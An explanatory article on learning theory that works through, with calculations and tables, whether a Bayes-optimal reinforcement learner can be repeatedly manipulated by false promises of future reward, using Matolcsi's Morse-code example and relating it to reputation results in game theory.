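# Whether Bayesian reinforcement learners can be manipulated by promises of future reward

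## The learner, its prior and what a promise is

Reinforcement learning is the study of systems that learn how to act by trial and error. The system repeatedly takes an action, then receives some data and a numerical reward. It starts without knowing how its surroundings work or which actions bring reward. A Bayesian reinforcement learner has a list of hypotheses about its surroundings and a probability for each. It revises the probabilities as data come in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward given those probabilities.

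Some of the hypotheses may make a small sacrifice now worthwhile by predicting that it will lead to a large reward later. Suppose the learner observes exactly the signals that such a hypothesis predicts and makes the sacrifice, but the reward never arrives. Then new signals point to another reward further off. Can this go on, with the learner making a sacrifice each time? David Matolcsi posed the question in this form in a February 2023 post on the internet forum LessWrong, using a string of false messages in Morse code as his example. He was writing about infra-Bayesianism, which the forum's topic page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, presents as an approach to learning and decision-making built on imprecise probability and meant for learners whose hypotheses are all wrong.

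### Environments, policies and discounting

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) explains the standard vocabulary using the example of a bird in front of some levers. When the bird steps on a lever, a mechanism it cannot see determines whether seeds drop from a feeder or nothing happens.

The mechanism is the bird's *environment*, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the action just taken. The *history* is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after any possible history. "Always step on Lever 1" is a policy, and so is "two times in three, step on the lever with the best record, and otherwise pick at random".

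The environment's response may depend on the whole history. For example, one of Gelb's levers could give a reward half the time if it was the last lever the bird used, and every time otherwise. Much of the practical literature instead assumes that the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption, and a theory of promises must drop it too, because a promised reward depends on what the learner did many turns earlier. Leike still assumes a clean boundary between learner and environment, so that the learner affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment affects the learner only through observations and rewards. This fits a chess program well but a robot rather badly, because a robot is part of the world it acts on.

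Rewards that go on for ever can add up to infinity, so the learner counts later rewards for less. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, a reward t turns away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The total is

V = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where the factor in front keeps V between 0 and 1 as long as each single reward lies between 0 and 1. Gelb's justification is homely: a bird that doesn't know when it will die should care more about today's seeds than next year's. The *effective horizon*, H = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many turns ahead the learner cares about. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 turns. "Roughly" matters, because a reward 100 turns off still counts for 37% of its face value. Leike defines the horizon more carefully, as the number of turns after which only a chosen fraction of the total weight remains, and for γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 5% that comes to 299 turns.

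The scale of the rewards is a convention, because multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the best policy. Some authors minimize losses instead of maximizing rewards, which is equivalent.

### Hypotheses, updating and the best policy by one's own lights

The *hypothesis class* is the set of environments to which the learner assigns a starting probability, and these probabilities make up its *prior*. A *full-support prior* gives every environment in the class a probability greater than zero.

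Let the bird know already that Lever 1 pays half the time. About Lever 2 it has two hypotheses: *generous*, under which the lever pays 80% of the time, and *stingy*, under which it pays 20% of the time. Its prior is 0.4 for generous and 0.6 for stingy. It steps on Lever 2 and seeds fall. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to this observation, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

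P(generous | seeds) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73.

The result is the *posterior*. Another helping of seeds would raise it to 0.91, whereas an empty feeder on the first step would have cut it from 0.4 to 0.14. The update depends only on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which for seeds is four to one in favour of generous. An observation can therefore be wildly improbable on every hypothesis in the class and still shift nearly all the weight to the one that made it least improbable. Leike adds that a hypothesis that predicts the next observation with certainty drops out at its first mistake, while a probabilistic one only loses weight, a distinction that bears on broken promises.

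The *Bayes-optimal policy* is the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under the learner's own prior. To find it, one calculates how much reward each policy would get in each environment, averages over the environments with the prior as weights, and takes the policy with the highest average. For the bird, Lever 2 gives seeds on the first step with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is worse than Lever 1's 0.5. A bird that considered only the next reward would therefore stay on Lever 1. Another policy is to try Lever 2 once, keep using it if seeds fall, and otherwise use Lever 1 for ever. Its expected reward is 0.44 on the first step and 0.56 on every later step. The later figure is an average over two outcomes. With probability 0.44, seeds fell and Lever 2 now has an estimated 64% chance of giving seeds on each step, and with probability 0.56, the bird is back at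 0.5. The policy is worth 0.44(1 − γ) + 0.56γ, which is more than 0.5 when γ is above one half. The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well, since it can also give up on Lever 2 after a run of failures.

A patient Bayes-optimal learner will knowingly take a worse payoff now for the chance of a better one later. This is reasonable, and a promise works through the same calculation. Leike points out that reaching a history does not change what the Bayes-optimal policy prescribed for it beforehand. How the learner will respond to any sequence of signals is therefore implicit in its prior, hypothesis class and discounting before the first turn.

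AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known learner of this type. It is the Bayes-optimal learner for the class of all computable environments (strictly, a slightly wider class). Its prior favours simple environments, giving each a weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Program length depends on the programming language, so there is a family of AIXIs. No computer can run any of them exactly.

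### Regret

The *regret* of a policy π in environment e is V*(e) − V(π, e), where V(π, e) is the policy's expected reward in e and V*(e) is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve there. Regret therefore compares the bird with one that knows the mechanism. *Bayesian regret* is the average regret over the hypothesis class, weighted by the prior. The results for the bird's two policies at γ = 0.99 are as follows.

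| Policy | Regret if generous | Regret if stingy | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1 for ever | 0.300 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Try Lever 2 once, keep to it if it pays | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.061 |

Trying the lever loses the bird some reward if the lever is stingy and gains it a good deal if the lever is generous. The Bayes-optimal policy also has the lowest Bayesian regret. A bird that knew the mechanism would earn 0.62 on average whatever the ignorant bird does, and regret is that fixed number minus the ignorant bird's average reward, so the policy with the highest average reward has the lowest regret. An environment with prior probability zero adds nothing to the average, so a policy can do arbitrarily badly there and still be Bayes-optimal. A prior with full support makes every environment in the class count toward the average, but environments outside the class still don't count.

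### Environments outside the class, indifferent environments and traps

A true environment is *realizable* for a learner when it belongs to the learner's hypothesis class. Suppose that Lever 2 in fact pays on every second step. This environment is neither generous nor stingy, so it is not realizable for the bird. Seeds multiply the odds of generous by four and an empty feeder divides them by four, so the bird's probability for generous returns to 0.4 after every two steps, and the bird never learns the simple pattern.

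Leike assumes realizability, meaning that the learner's class of environments includes the true one. He calls the assumption weak if the class is large enough, for instance all computable environments, and notes that current physics gives no reason to think the universe falls outside that class. Matolcsi (2023), in *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, takes it as certain that a real learner's class will leave out the true environment, because the world is too big to model down to the atom and contains the learner itself. The two are mostly discussing different learners, since Leike's answer suits an ideal like AIXI and Matolcsi's objection applies to any learner that has to fit inside a machine. This difference matters for false promises because an environment that keeps making them may or may not be in the learner's class.

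An environment is *oblivious* if its observations do not depend on the learner's actions. For example, carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. Actions can still affect the reward directly, since an umbrella is a nuisance to carry. A learner may well be in an oblivious environment without knowing it, and its class may contain hypotheses under which carrying the umbrella keeps the rain away.

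A *trap* is an action whose consequences can never be undone, such as burning the only copy of a manuscript. In an example Gelb takes from Hutter, there are two possible worlds. In one, going left on the first turn leads to heaven for ever and going right leads to hell for ever; in the other, the directions are reversed. A learner that gives the left-is-heaven world a probability of 0.4 and its opposite 0.6 should go right, but with probability 0.4 it ends up in hell for ever and learns of its mistake too late to correct it. No policy has low regret in both worlds, so the two do not form a *learnable* class. A class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that goes to zero in every member of the class as γ approaches 1.

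### Promises, and what counts as manipulation

The learner receives only observations and rewards from the environment, so a promise must be a pattern of observations that some of the learner's hypotheses link to later reward. Under a *promise hypothesis*, a recognisable signal appears and, if the learner then takes a particular action that gives up immediate reward, a specified reward follows. *Compliance* means taking that action because of the promised reward.

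A signal has meaning for a learner only through the learner's hypotheses about what the signal is connected with. A school bell at noon, for example, means lunch to the pupils but is just a noise to a passer-by. Similarly, a pattern of dots and dashes may spell out an English sentence in some code, which helps a human reader follow the example, but it has no effect on a learner that has no hypothesis connecting the pattern with anything. Another learner might have a hypothesis under which the reward comes to those who do the opposite of what the sentence asks, and the same pattern would then give it a reason to refuse.

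The learner's trust in a promise is just the posterior probability of the hypotheses under which the promise comes true. Seeing the signal raises that probability only to the extent that those hypotheses made the signal more likely than their rivals did. If a bell signals lunch, but half the hypotheses in the class predict the same bell without lunch, hearing it is only weak evidence that lunch will follow.

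The learner is *manipulated* when signals from the true environment cause it to repeatedly take an action that is worse in that environment. Suppose the display at a bus stop shows five minutes, counts down to one, and jumps back to five. No bus is coming, and a passenger who keeps waiting would get home sooner by walking. The definition requires repetition because any sensible person risks wasting one wait to find out whether the display is right, just as the bird tries a stingy lever once. The signals must cause the behaviour, which excludes ordinary error. This passenger would have left long ago if the display were blank, whereas someone who stays because they overestimate the distance home has simply made a mistake. An action that is worse in the true environment can still be the best choice given what the learner had reason to think. This is the position of a manipulated Bayes-optimal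 learner, which makes no error by its own prior. The definition also doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. A faulty display is enough, and an *always-lying environment* is only one that keeps sending the signals and never delivers the reward.

This failure differs from a corrupted reward signal, where the reward that the learner observes is itself wrong, as when a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies that problem. It also differs from a change of goals, which *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines in agents that can rewrite their own code. A learner that has complied with a thousand false promises still has the goals it started with, and it has an accurate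 record of how little reward it has received.

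## A repeated false promise, step by step

The Morse-code example comes from Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). On each turn, the learner plays X or Y and observes 0 or 1. Matolcsi counts losses, so lower numbers are better. Playing Y adds 1 to the loss and observing a 1 adds 10, while playing X and observing a 0 add nothing.

The environment is oblivious, so playing Y carries a penalty of 1 with no benefit, and the best policy is to play X on every turn. This fact isn't built into the learner, whose class contains hypotheses under which Y makes 0s more likely. Y would be worth playing if it lowered the chance of a 1 by more than ten percentage points, because the penalty for a 1 is ten times the penalty for Y.

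The example depends on those hypotheses, because a false promise can only work on a learner that thinks its actions might affect its observations. Matolcsi points out that a Bayes-optimal learner would never play Y if every hypothesis in the class were oblivious and at least one of them gave every finite sequence of observations some chance of occurring. Replacing a Y with an X anywhere in its policy would save 1 and leave all the observations unchanged.

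The learner first tries both actions and finds no connection between them and the observations. Before it can settle on X, it notices that the observations so far keep spelling out the same message in Morse code. According to the message, the learner's actions have made no difference up to now, but if it plays Y until turn 1,000, it will get 1,000 turns of 0s. The learner plays Y until turn 1,000. The promised 0s don't come, and the observations start repeating a new message, "Sorry, I lied last time, but I'm telling the truth now, promise!" This time the deadline is turn 10,000 and the reward is 10,000 turns of 0s. The pattern continues, with each deadline ten times as late as the one before.

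### Why the learner believes the message

The message is very strong evidence if the learner's other hypotheses make it very improbable. This is why a learner that has found no effect of its actions can then risk a thousand turns on the chance that they have one.

Under one hypothesis, each observation is a fair coin toss, so any particular string of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ. A promise hypothesis predicts the exact message received, so it gives the same n bits a probability of about 1. Each bit of the message therefore doubles the odds in favour of the promise hypothesis. If the odds start at a million to one against it, they are about even after 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. After 40 bits, which is still a very short message, they are about a million to one in favour.

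Evidence this strong is ordinary. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at most one to a million. After he says his name, the listener would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says the same. Hearing his name has moved the odds by a factor of 20 million, which is about 24 bits of evidence.

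The comparison with a coin shows that the message did not arise by chance, but not that it is true. In *Weak evidence is common*, a half-joking reply to Xu, someone asks whether the author is evil. The author's "no" provides at most about one bit of evidence, because an evil person would have said the same.

The same is true of the Morse code if the learner has a hypothesis under which exactly this message appears and no reward follows. Suppose the learner assigns a prior probability of one in a million to each of the two promises, true and false, and the rest to the fair coin. The probabilities change as follows as the message comes in.

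| Bits of the message seen | Promise is true | Promise is false | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.323 |
| 30 | 0.4998 | 0.4998 | 0.0005 |
| 40 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.0000005 |

After 40 bits, the coin hypothesis has almost no probability left, but the odds between a true promise and a false one have not changed, and a longer message would not change them. The learner's eventual trust in the promise is therefore set by its prior. Of the prior weight on hypotheses that predict the message, it is the share on those in which the reward arrives. Matolcsi's prior makes this share at least one half, because it gives the true-promise hypotheses a relatively high probability and the message is very improbable under every other hypothesis in the class.

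Repetition adds less evidence than one might expect. A learner could have a hypothesis that the environment picks a block of bits at random and then repeats it for ever. During the first reading of the message, this hypothesis predicts the bits as poorly as the coin hypothesis does, but from the second reading on it predicts every bit, so further repeats don't count against it. If the learner ends up discarding it in favour of the promise, all the evidence for doing so came from the first reading.

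### When playing Y is worth the price

A learner that believes the promise will comply only if it values the promised reward more than what it gives up by complying, which depends partly on its discount factor.

Let the learner have to play the costly action for m turns, at a cost of c per turn, after which a true promise brings a gain of g per turn for L turns. Let p be its probability that the promise is true. The cost, discounted to the present, is

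c(1 + γ + … + γᵐ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ).

The reward starts m turns later and arrives only with probability p, so its expected value is

p·g(γᵐ + γᵐ⁺¹ + … + γᵐ⁺ᴸ⁻¹) = p·g·γᵐ(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears on both sides and cancels. The learner complies if

p·g·γᵐ(1 − γᴸ) > c(1 − γᵐ).

This assumes that a true promise yields the reward only if the learner complies completely, that the learner's actions make no difference if the promise is false, and that accepting one promise doesn't affect what comes after it. The second assumption would fail if the learner also gave some probability q to the opposite hypothesis, under which the reward goes to a learner that ignores the message and keeps playing X. Refusing could then earn the reward too, so p in the condition would become p − q. If p = q, the message gives the learner no reason to change what it does.

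Once the learner has started to comply, it has no reason to stop before the deadline. The message keeps repeating, but p stays the same because a true promise and a false one both predict the repetition. As m shrinks each turn, the left side of the condition rises and the right side falls. The learner considers only what it still has to give up, which is less than before, and the reward, which is nearer. It does not continue because of what it has already given up.

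In the Morse-code example, c is 1 and Matolcsi takes g to be 10. That is the saving per turn if every promised turn would otherwise have brought a 1. If half of them would have brought 0s anyway, the average saving is only 5 per turn. With Matolcsi's g of 10 and p = 1/2, the expected gain is 5 per promised turn.

He then takes a shortcut. Instead of adding up whole stretches of turns, he compares the cost of a single turn t with the gain on a single turn 10t, when the reward is due. The gain is 9t turns away, so the learner pays if γ⁹ᵗ > 1/5, or in other words if

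t < ln 5 / (−9 ln γ).

The post prints this second inequality the wrong way round. For γ close to 1, −ln γ is approximately 1 − γ, so the limit is about (ln 5)/9, or 0.18, of an effective horizon. Matolcsi concludes that the learner keeps acting on the false promise until about then and that its regret is not negligible.

The shortcut closely estimates the latest turn at which the learner will accept a new promise. It gives 0.179 effective horizons, while the full condition, with compliance from turn t to turn 10t and then 10t turns of reward, gives 0.183. But a learner that accepts at turn t keeps complying until turn 10t, which can be as late as 1.8 effective horizons. The shortcut therefore understates the damage, measured in turns, by up to a factor of ten.

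How much of this the learner suffers depends on when the deadlines fall. With γ = 0.999, an effective horizon of 1,000 turns, it accepts the first message but rejects the second, because 9,000 more turns of Y are far too many to be worthwhile. It would accept the second message only with an effective horizon of at least about 5,500 turns. With γ = 0.9999, it accepts both messages and rejects the third.

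Because of discounting, the damage is best measured as a share of *discounted life*. This share is the total weight of the turns spent on Y divided by the total weight of all turns. If the learner complied from the start, it would be 63% for both of these discount factors. For other discount factors, it could be as low as 17% or as high as 84%.

### Promises that double in length

Deadlines that grow by a factor of ten leave long gaps, and a learner may decide that pursuing the next promise means giving up too much other reward. Doubling the deadlines instead gives a cleaner result. The following example adapts Matolcsi's with different numbers.

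New promises appear at turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The promise at turn n is that n turns of Y will bring n turns of reward, starting at turn 2n. At turn 2n, the next promise appears instead of the reward. As before, p = 1/2, g = 10 and c = 1, and γ is 0.999. The calculation keeps p at 1/2 after every broken promise, which requires a prior designed to have that effect.

Since the price and the reward last equally long, m = L = n, and the factor 1 − γⁿ cancels from the compliance condition. What is left is

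γⁿ > c/(p·g) = 0.2.

The learner complies if n is below ln 5/(−ln 0.999), which is about 1,609. The table gives the discounted loss from complying and the expected discounted reward, both as the learner evaluates them when the promise appears. It also gives the share of the learner's discounted life spent on Y by the deadline.

| Promise at turn | γⁿ | Cost | Expected reward | Decision | Share of life spent on Y by the deadline |
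|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 5 | comply | 0.1% |
| 128 | 0.880 | 120 | 529 | comply | 22.5% |
| 512 | 0.599 | 401 | 1,201 | comply | 64.1% |
| 1,024 | 0.359 | 641 | 1,151 | comply | 87.1% |
| 2,048 | 0.129 | 871 | 561 | refuse | 87.1% |

At turn 1,024, after ten broken promises, the learner still calculates that the eleventh is worth accepting, because the expected reward is nearly twice what it gives up by playing Y. It plays Y for another 1,024 turns. At turn 2,048 it refuses for the first time. It considers the twelfth promise exactly as likely to be kept as the first, but the reward is now too far away to justify the wait. It refuses every later promise too, because the rewards are even further away. By turn 2,048 it has spent about 87% of its discounted life on the worse action and received nothing in return.

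The promise at turn 1,024 also shows why the learner doesn't give up halfway. It needs p to be above 28% to accept the promise, but only 10% to continue with 512 turns left, and 1 in 6,400 on the last turn before the deadline. A learner with p at one half therefore wouldn't quit. At turn 2,048, it would need a p of at least 78% to start, and starting late would not earn the reward, which requires complete compliance.

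The result is fairly sensitive to the size of the reward. If half of the promised 0s would have come anyway, g is 5 and the learner complies only while γⁿ is above 0.4. It then refuses at turn 1,024, after spending 64% of its discounted life on Y.

A thousand wasted turns matter less to a learner that looks a million turns ahead, but a more patient learner also accepts longer promises, and the two effects offset each other. Let N be the length at which γᴺ = 0.2. The last promise the learner accepts has length n, the largest power of two below N, so n is at least N/2 and less than N. The learner stops spending turns on Y just before turn 2n, which therefore lies between N and 2N. The fraction of its discounted life left at that point is about γ²ⁿ, which is at most γᴺ = 0.2 and more than γ²ᴺ = 0.2² = 0.04. It has spent the rest, between 80% and 96%, on Y. The fraction is approximate because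 the learner stops one turn before 2n, and the error disappears as γ approaches 1.

The share moves around between these limits without settling down, depending on where N falls between two powers of two:

| γ | Last promise accepted, at turn | Share of discounted life spent on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 128 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 1,024 | 87% |
| 0.9999 | 8,192 | 81% |
| 0.99999 | 131,072 | 93% |

The learner loses 1 each turn it plays Y, so its regret in this environment stays between 0.80 and 0.96 per turn, on a scale where the worst possible turn loses 11. That is only 7% to 9% of the scale, but it doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1. Regret would be a larger part of the scale if the loss c were larger and the reward grew in proportion.

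The harm doesn't fade because each promise takes twice as long as the last. That is one turn more than all the earlier promises together, so the time wasted grows in proportion to the total time. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) uses the same spacing in a case with no promises or actions. A learner watches a sequence of coin tosses and assumes that the coin has some fixed bias, with all biases equally likely at first. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, and that side then never appears in the next run, which is twice as long. Its predictions never settle near anything useful. A pattern can therefore mislead a Bayesian learner repeatedly without any message, if the learner's hypothesis class leaves the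 pattern out and the runs lengthen as fast as its experience grows, though a promise also gives the learner a reason to comply.

### What Matolcsi concludes

Matolcsi concludes only that, for certain priors over a learnable class, a Bayes-optimal learner will play the worse action for most of its life in an environment outside its class that keeps sending false messages. No hypothesis in the class need contain a trap, because each promise concerns a fixed number of turns, and any fixed number becomes negligible as γ approaches 1. "Most of its life" is accurate for the doubling promises, but with Matolcsi's own deadlines it is accurate only for some discount factors.

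Matolcsi cautions that the example seems to need a contrived prior. For every deadline, the learner must give a fairly high probability to a separate hypothesis under which the Morse code appears and compliance brings the reward. Almost none of its other hypotheses must predict the Morse code, because otherwise the message would no longer be evidence for the promise. Nobody would choose such a prior without having the example in mind, and Matolcsi leaves open whether a learner whose prior favours simple hypotheses could be fooled in a similar way.

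The comments below the post don't discuss the Morse code, but one responds to a related example of Matolcsi's, in which an infra-Bayesian learner touches a hot stove after being burned many times. The commenter replies that the learner is exploring, and that with a rich enough prior there might always be some way in which touching the stove does good, so it has to keep trying. This is a fair defence of the first few tests in the doubling example, which sacrificed almost nothing and could have revealed a large reward, but a poor defence of the last one. As γ approaches 1, a learner that explores well in a learnable class spends a smaller and smaller share of its life exploring, whereas the learner in the doubling example never spends less than about four fifths of its life testing promises.

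## How the prior decides how many broken promises are believed

The calculation for the doubling promises assumed that the learner's trust stays at one half after every broken promise, but whether it does depends on the prior. Some learners accept no promises, some give up after about ten, and some trust the next promise more after each broken one. The *sender* is whatever part of the environment produces the signals.

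### Learners that ignore every promise

One action *dominates* another if it gives a better result whatever the observation turns out to be, as X dominates Y in the Morse-code example. A Bayes-optimal learner with only oblivious hypotheses never plays a dominated action, because if it switched to the better action and then carried on as though it hadn't, that turn would go better and all the others would stay the same.

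The reasoning also requires at least one hypothesis that gives every finite sequence of observations a nonzero probability. If every hypothesis gave the Morse code a probability of zero, nothing the learner did after seeing it would affect its expected loss, so a Bayes-optimal policy could prescribe anything from then on. A fair-coin hypothesis with any nonzero weight in the prior meets this requirement.

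The result holds even if the true environment is outside the class, which is rare for a guarantee of this kind. But the protection is crude, because the learner would never find out if playing Y really did bring a thousand turns of 0s. The proof also fails if any hypothesis with positive weight makes observations depend on actions. Giving such a hypothesis a small weight offers little protection, since a short message can outweigh it.

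### How fast trust falls

Suppose the learner's prior now allows for promises being true. Under hypothesis k, the k-th promise is the first true one. The prior gives hypothesis k a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so hypothesis 1 gets 1/2 and hypothesis 2 gets 1/4. All the hypotheses predict the same messages, so the learner can distinguish them only by whether the promised reward arrives.

Suppose the learner has complied with N promises and received nothing. Hypotheses 1 to N each predicted a reward that didn't come, so the learner rules them out. The remaining weights are 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾, 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺²⁾ and so on, which add up to 2⁻ᴺ. Hypothesis N + 1 has half of that total, so the learner assigns probability 1/2 to the next promise being kept, whatever N is.

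For any other weights w₁, w₂, …, the same reasoning gives

P(next promise is true) = w_{N+1} / (w_{N+1} + w_{N+2} + …).

The learner's trust depends on how steeply the weights fall from this point on, not on how small they already are. The table compares three priors.

| Weight of hypothesis k | Trust in 1st promise | 2nd | 3rd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.091 |
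| 2⁻ᵏ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| proportional to 2^(−k²) | 0.886 | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.9999995 |

The learner in the last row considers a long run of lies so improbable that each new lie makes it more confident that the next promise will be kept. The learner in the first row is the only one of the three to become sceptical, even though it gives much more weight to rewards that arrive late.

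Each of the first two priors follows from a simple view of the sender. If the learner is certain that the sender keeps each promise with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the probability that the k-th promise is the first true one is 2⁻ᵏ, as in the second row. If the learner instead considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, averaging over the rates gives 1/(k(k + 1)), as in the first row. Broken promises therefore lower the trust of a learner that is unsure of the sender's reliability, but not of one that is certain of the rate. This makes the constant trust in the doubling example less contrived than it looks, although the learner must still give such a sender a fairly high prior probability.

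If complying loses 1 per turn and a kept promise gains 10 per turn, the compliance condition fails whenever trust is below 0.1, however patient the learner is. The open-minded learner therefore accepts at most nine false promises. When γ = 0.999 and each promise is twice as long as the last, it refuses the eighth, at turn 128, after spending 12% of its discounted life on Y. The learner with constant trust spent 87% of its discounted life there.

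### The missing hypothesis

The always-lying environment produces the same observations as hypothesis k until the k-th promise falls due, so it is the limit of these hypotheses as k grows. But it is not in the class, and it gets no prior weight because the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … already add up to 1. The learner is therefore certain from the start that the sender will eventually keep a promise, even though the prior has full support on its class. No number of broken promises can change this, because the prior gives N of them in a row a probability of 2⁻ᴺ, which is never zero, so the learner can always update by Bayes' rule, which keeps the weight of the always-lying environment at zero.

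*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of failure in general. A theorem by Joseph Doob, often used to defend Bayesian learning, implies that for any hypothesis about an infinite sequence of data, the learner's probability converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of sequences that has prior probability zero. But the actual sequence may belong to that set. Gong and colleagues point out that if every finite history has positive probability and some claim has a prior probability of 1, the learner remains certain of the claim on every sequence that makes it false, and cannot distinguish this certainty from certainty about a truth.

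Their example is the claim that the proportion of heads in an endless series of coin tosses settles to some limit. A learner that assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias is certain of this. Gelb's coin lands in runs of doubling length, so its proportion of heads keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, but the learner remains certain that it will settle.

### A bound on broken promises

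Now add the always-lying environment to the class with a prior weight of w₀, and scale down the other weights to make room.

Let p be the learner's probability that the current promise is true. It complies, and no reward comes. The learner had given this outcome a probability of 1 − p, whereas the always-lying environment predicted it with certainty, so Bayes' rule divides the weight of the always-lying environment by 1 − p. If the learner complies only when p is at least q, each broken promise it acts on multiplies this weight by at least 1/(1 − q). In between, the weight never falls, because the always-lying environment predicts everything the learner observes. After N such promises it is at least w₀/(1 − q)ᴺ. A probability can't be more than 1, so

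(1 − q)ᴺ ≥ w₀, or N ≤ ln(1/w₀) / −ln(1 − q).

For w₀ = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and q = 0.1, the bound is 131 promises. Priors that keep the learner's trust at exactly 0.1 each time reach this bound. A more trusting learner believes fewer broken promises, because breaking a promise it believed with probability 1/2 doubles the weight of the always-lying environment, while breaking one it believed with probability 0.1 raises that weight by only a ninth.

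With the weights 2⁻ᵏ, trust starts at one half, so compliance ends long before the bound.

| Promise | At turn | Trust in it | Probability that the sender always lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.500 | 0.000001 |
| 11th | 1,024 | 0.4995 | 0.001 |
| 17th | 65,536 | 0.471 | 0.059 |
| 20th | 524,288 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 21st | 1,048,576 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 22nd | 2,097,152 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 23rd | 4,194,304 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
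| 24th | 8,388,608 | 0.056 | 0.889 |

Trust barely changes for the first sixteen promises and then collapses within a few more. The 23rd promise is right at the threshold, so compliance lasts for about 23 promises. These span millions of turns, because the 23rd doesn't fall due until turn 8,388,608.

The added hypothesis makes no difference to a learner with an effective horizon of 1,000 turns. By turn 2,048, its trust has fallen only from 0.500 to 0.499, but it refuses at that point anyway because the promised reward is too far away. It therefore loses the same 87% of its discounted life.

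A larger w₀ does help. With γ = 0.999 and the doubling promises, the results are as follows.

| Prior probability that the sender always lies | Last promise accepted, at turn | Share of discounted life spent on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 1,024 | 87% |
| 1/1,000 | 512 | 64% |
| 1/100 | 256 | 40% |
| 1/10 | 32 | 6% |

A very patient learner with these weights keeps complying until about turn 8/w₀. To limit the damage, w₀ must therefore be at least on the order of 1/H, and preferably well above it. However, suspicion can also make a learner miss a real reward. A learner that initially assigns probability 1/10 to the sender always lying refuses the seventh promise, even if that promise is true.

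This argument also works if the always-lying environment isn't in the class. A hypothesis that the sender lies a hundred times and then tells the truth would protect the learner equally well for the first hundred promises, if it had the same weight. An approximate hypothesis also works, such as one in which the sender breaks each promise with probability 0.99. A broken promise then multiplies the hypothesis's weight by at least 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 instead of 1/0.9, and for the same prior weight and threshold the bound rises only from 131 promises to 145.

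### The same argument in the theory of reputation

Economists have known this argument since the 1980s as a result about how a player in a repeated game acquires a reputation. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) illustrates the setting with a chain store and a series of firms that consider entering its market. Each firm plays once and knows how the store treated earlier entrants. The firms assign a small probability μ to the store being a type that fights every entrant regardless of cost.

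Suppose the store fights every time. Each fight to which a firm had given a probability below r multiplies the probability of the always-fighting type by more than 1/r. This can happen at most ln μ / ln r times, after which the firms expect a fight and stay out. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) proves the bound by writing the posterior as μ divided by the product of the probabilities the opponents had given to the actions they then saw. Replacing "fights" with "breaks its promise", μ with w₀, and r with 1 − q gives the bound on broken promises.

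The store benefits from its reputation, which it builds by accepting losses from fighting early on, whereas a lying sender's reputation for lying protects the learner. Observers don't have to become convinced of the type in either case. Wolitzky notes that the opponents learn only that the player will keep taking the action, and a learner likewise needs to expect only that the next promise will be false.

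A more damaging difference for the learner is that each false promise can last twice as long as the one before, whereas every surprise in the repeated game takes one period. A patient player's loss in that game is proportional to (1 − δ) ln(1/μ), where δ is its discount factor. Wolitzky points out that μ can therefore be much smaller than 1 − δ without doing much harm. If each false promise took just one turn, even 131 of them would take up only about 12% of the discounted life of a learner with γ = 0.999. With doubling lengths, the loss grows in proportion to 1/w₀ instead of its logarithm, so the prior weight can no longer be so small. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) describes a similar problem in games that may end early, for instance because a successful currency attack topples the central bank. Play may stop long before the number of surprises reaches the bound, in which case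 the player never benefits from a reputation.

Levine and Fudenberg also have to modify their result when the players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies of the long-lived player may then look the same to its opponents. The same problem arises with promises, because a learner that refuses an offer can't tell whether the promise was true. The bound therefore counts only promises the learner acts on. This is also why Leike and Hutter can construct a "dogmatic prior" under which a learner never tests whether the bad outcomes it expects would happen.

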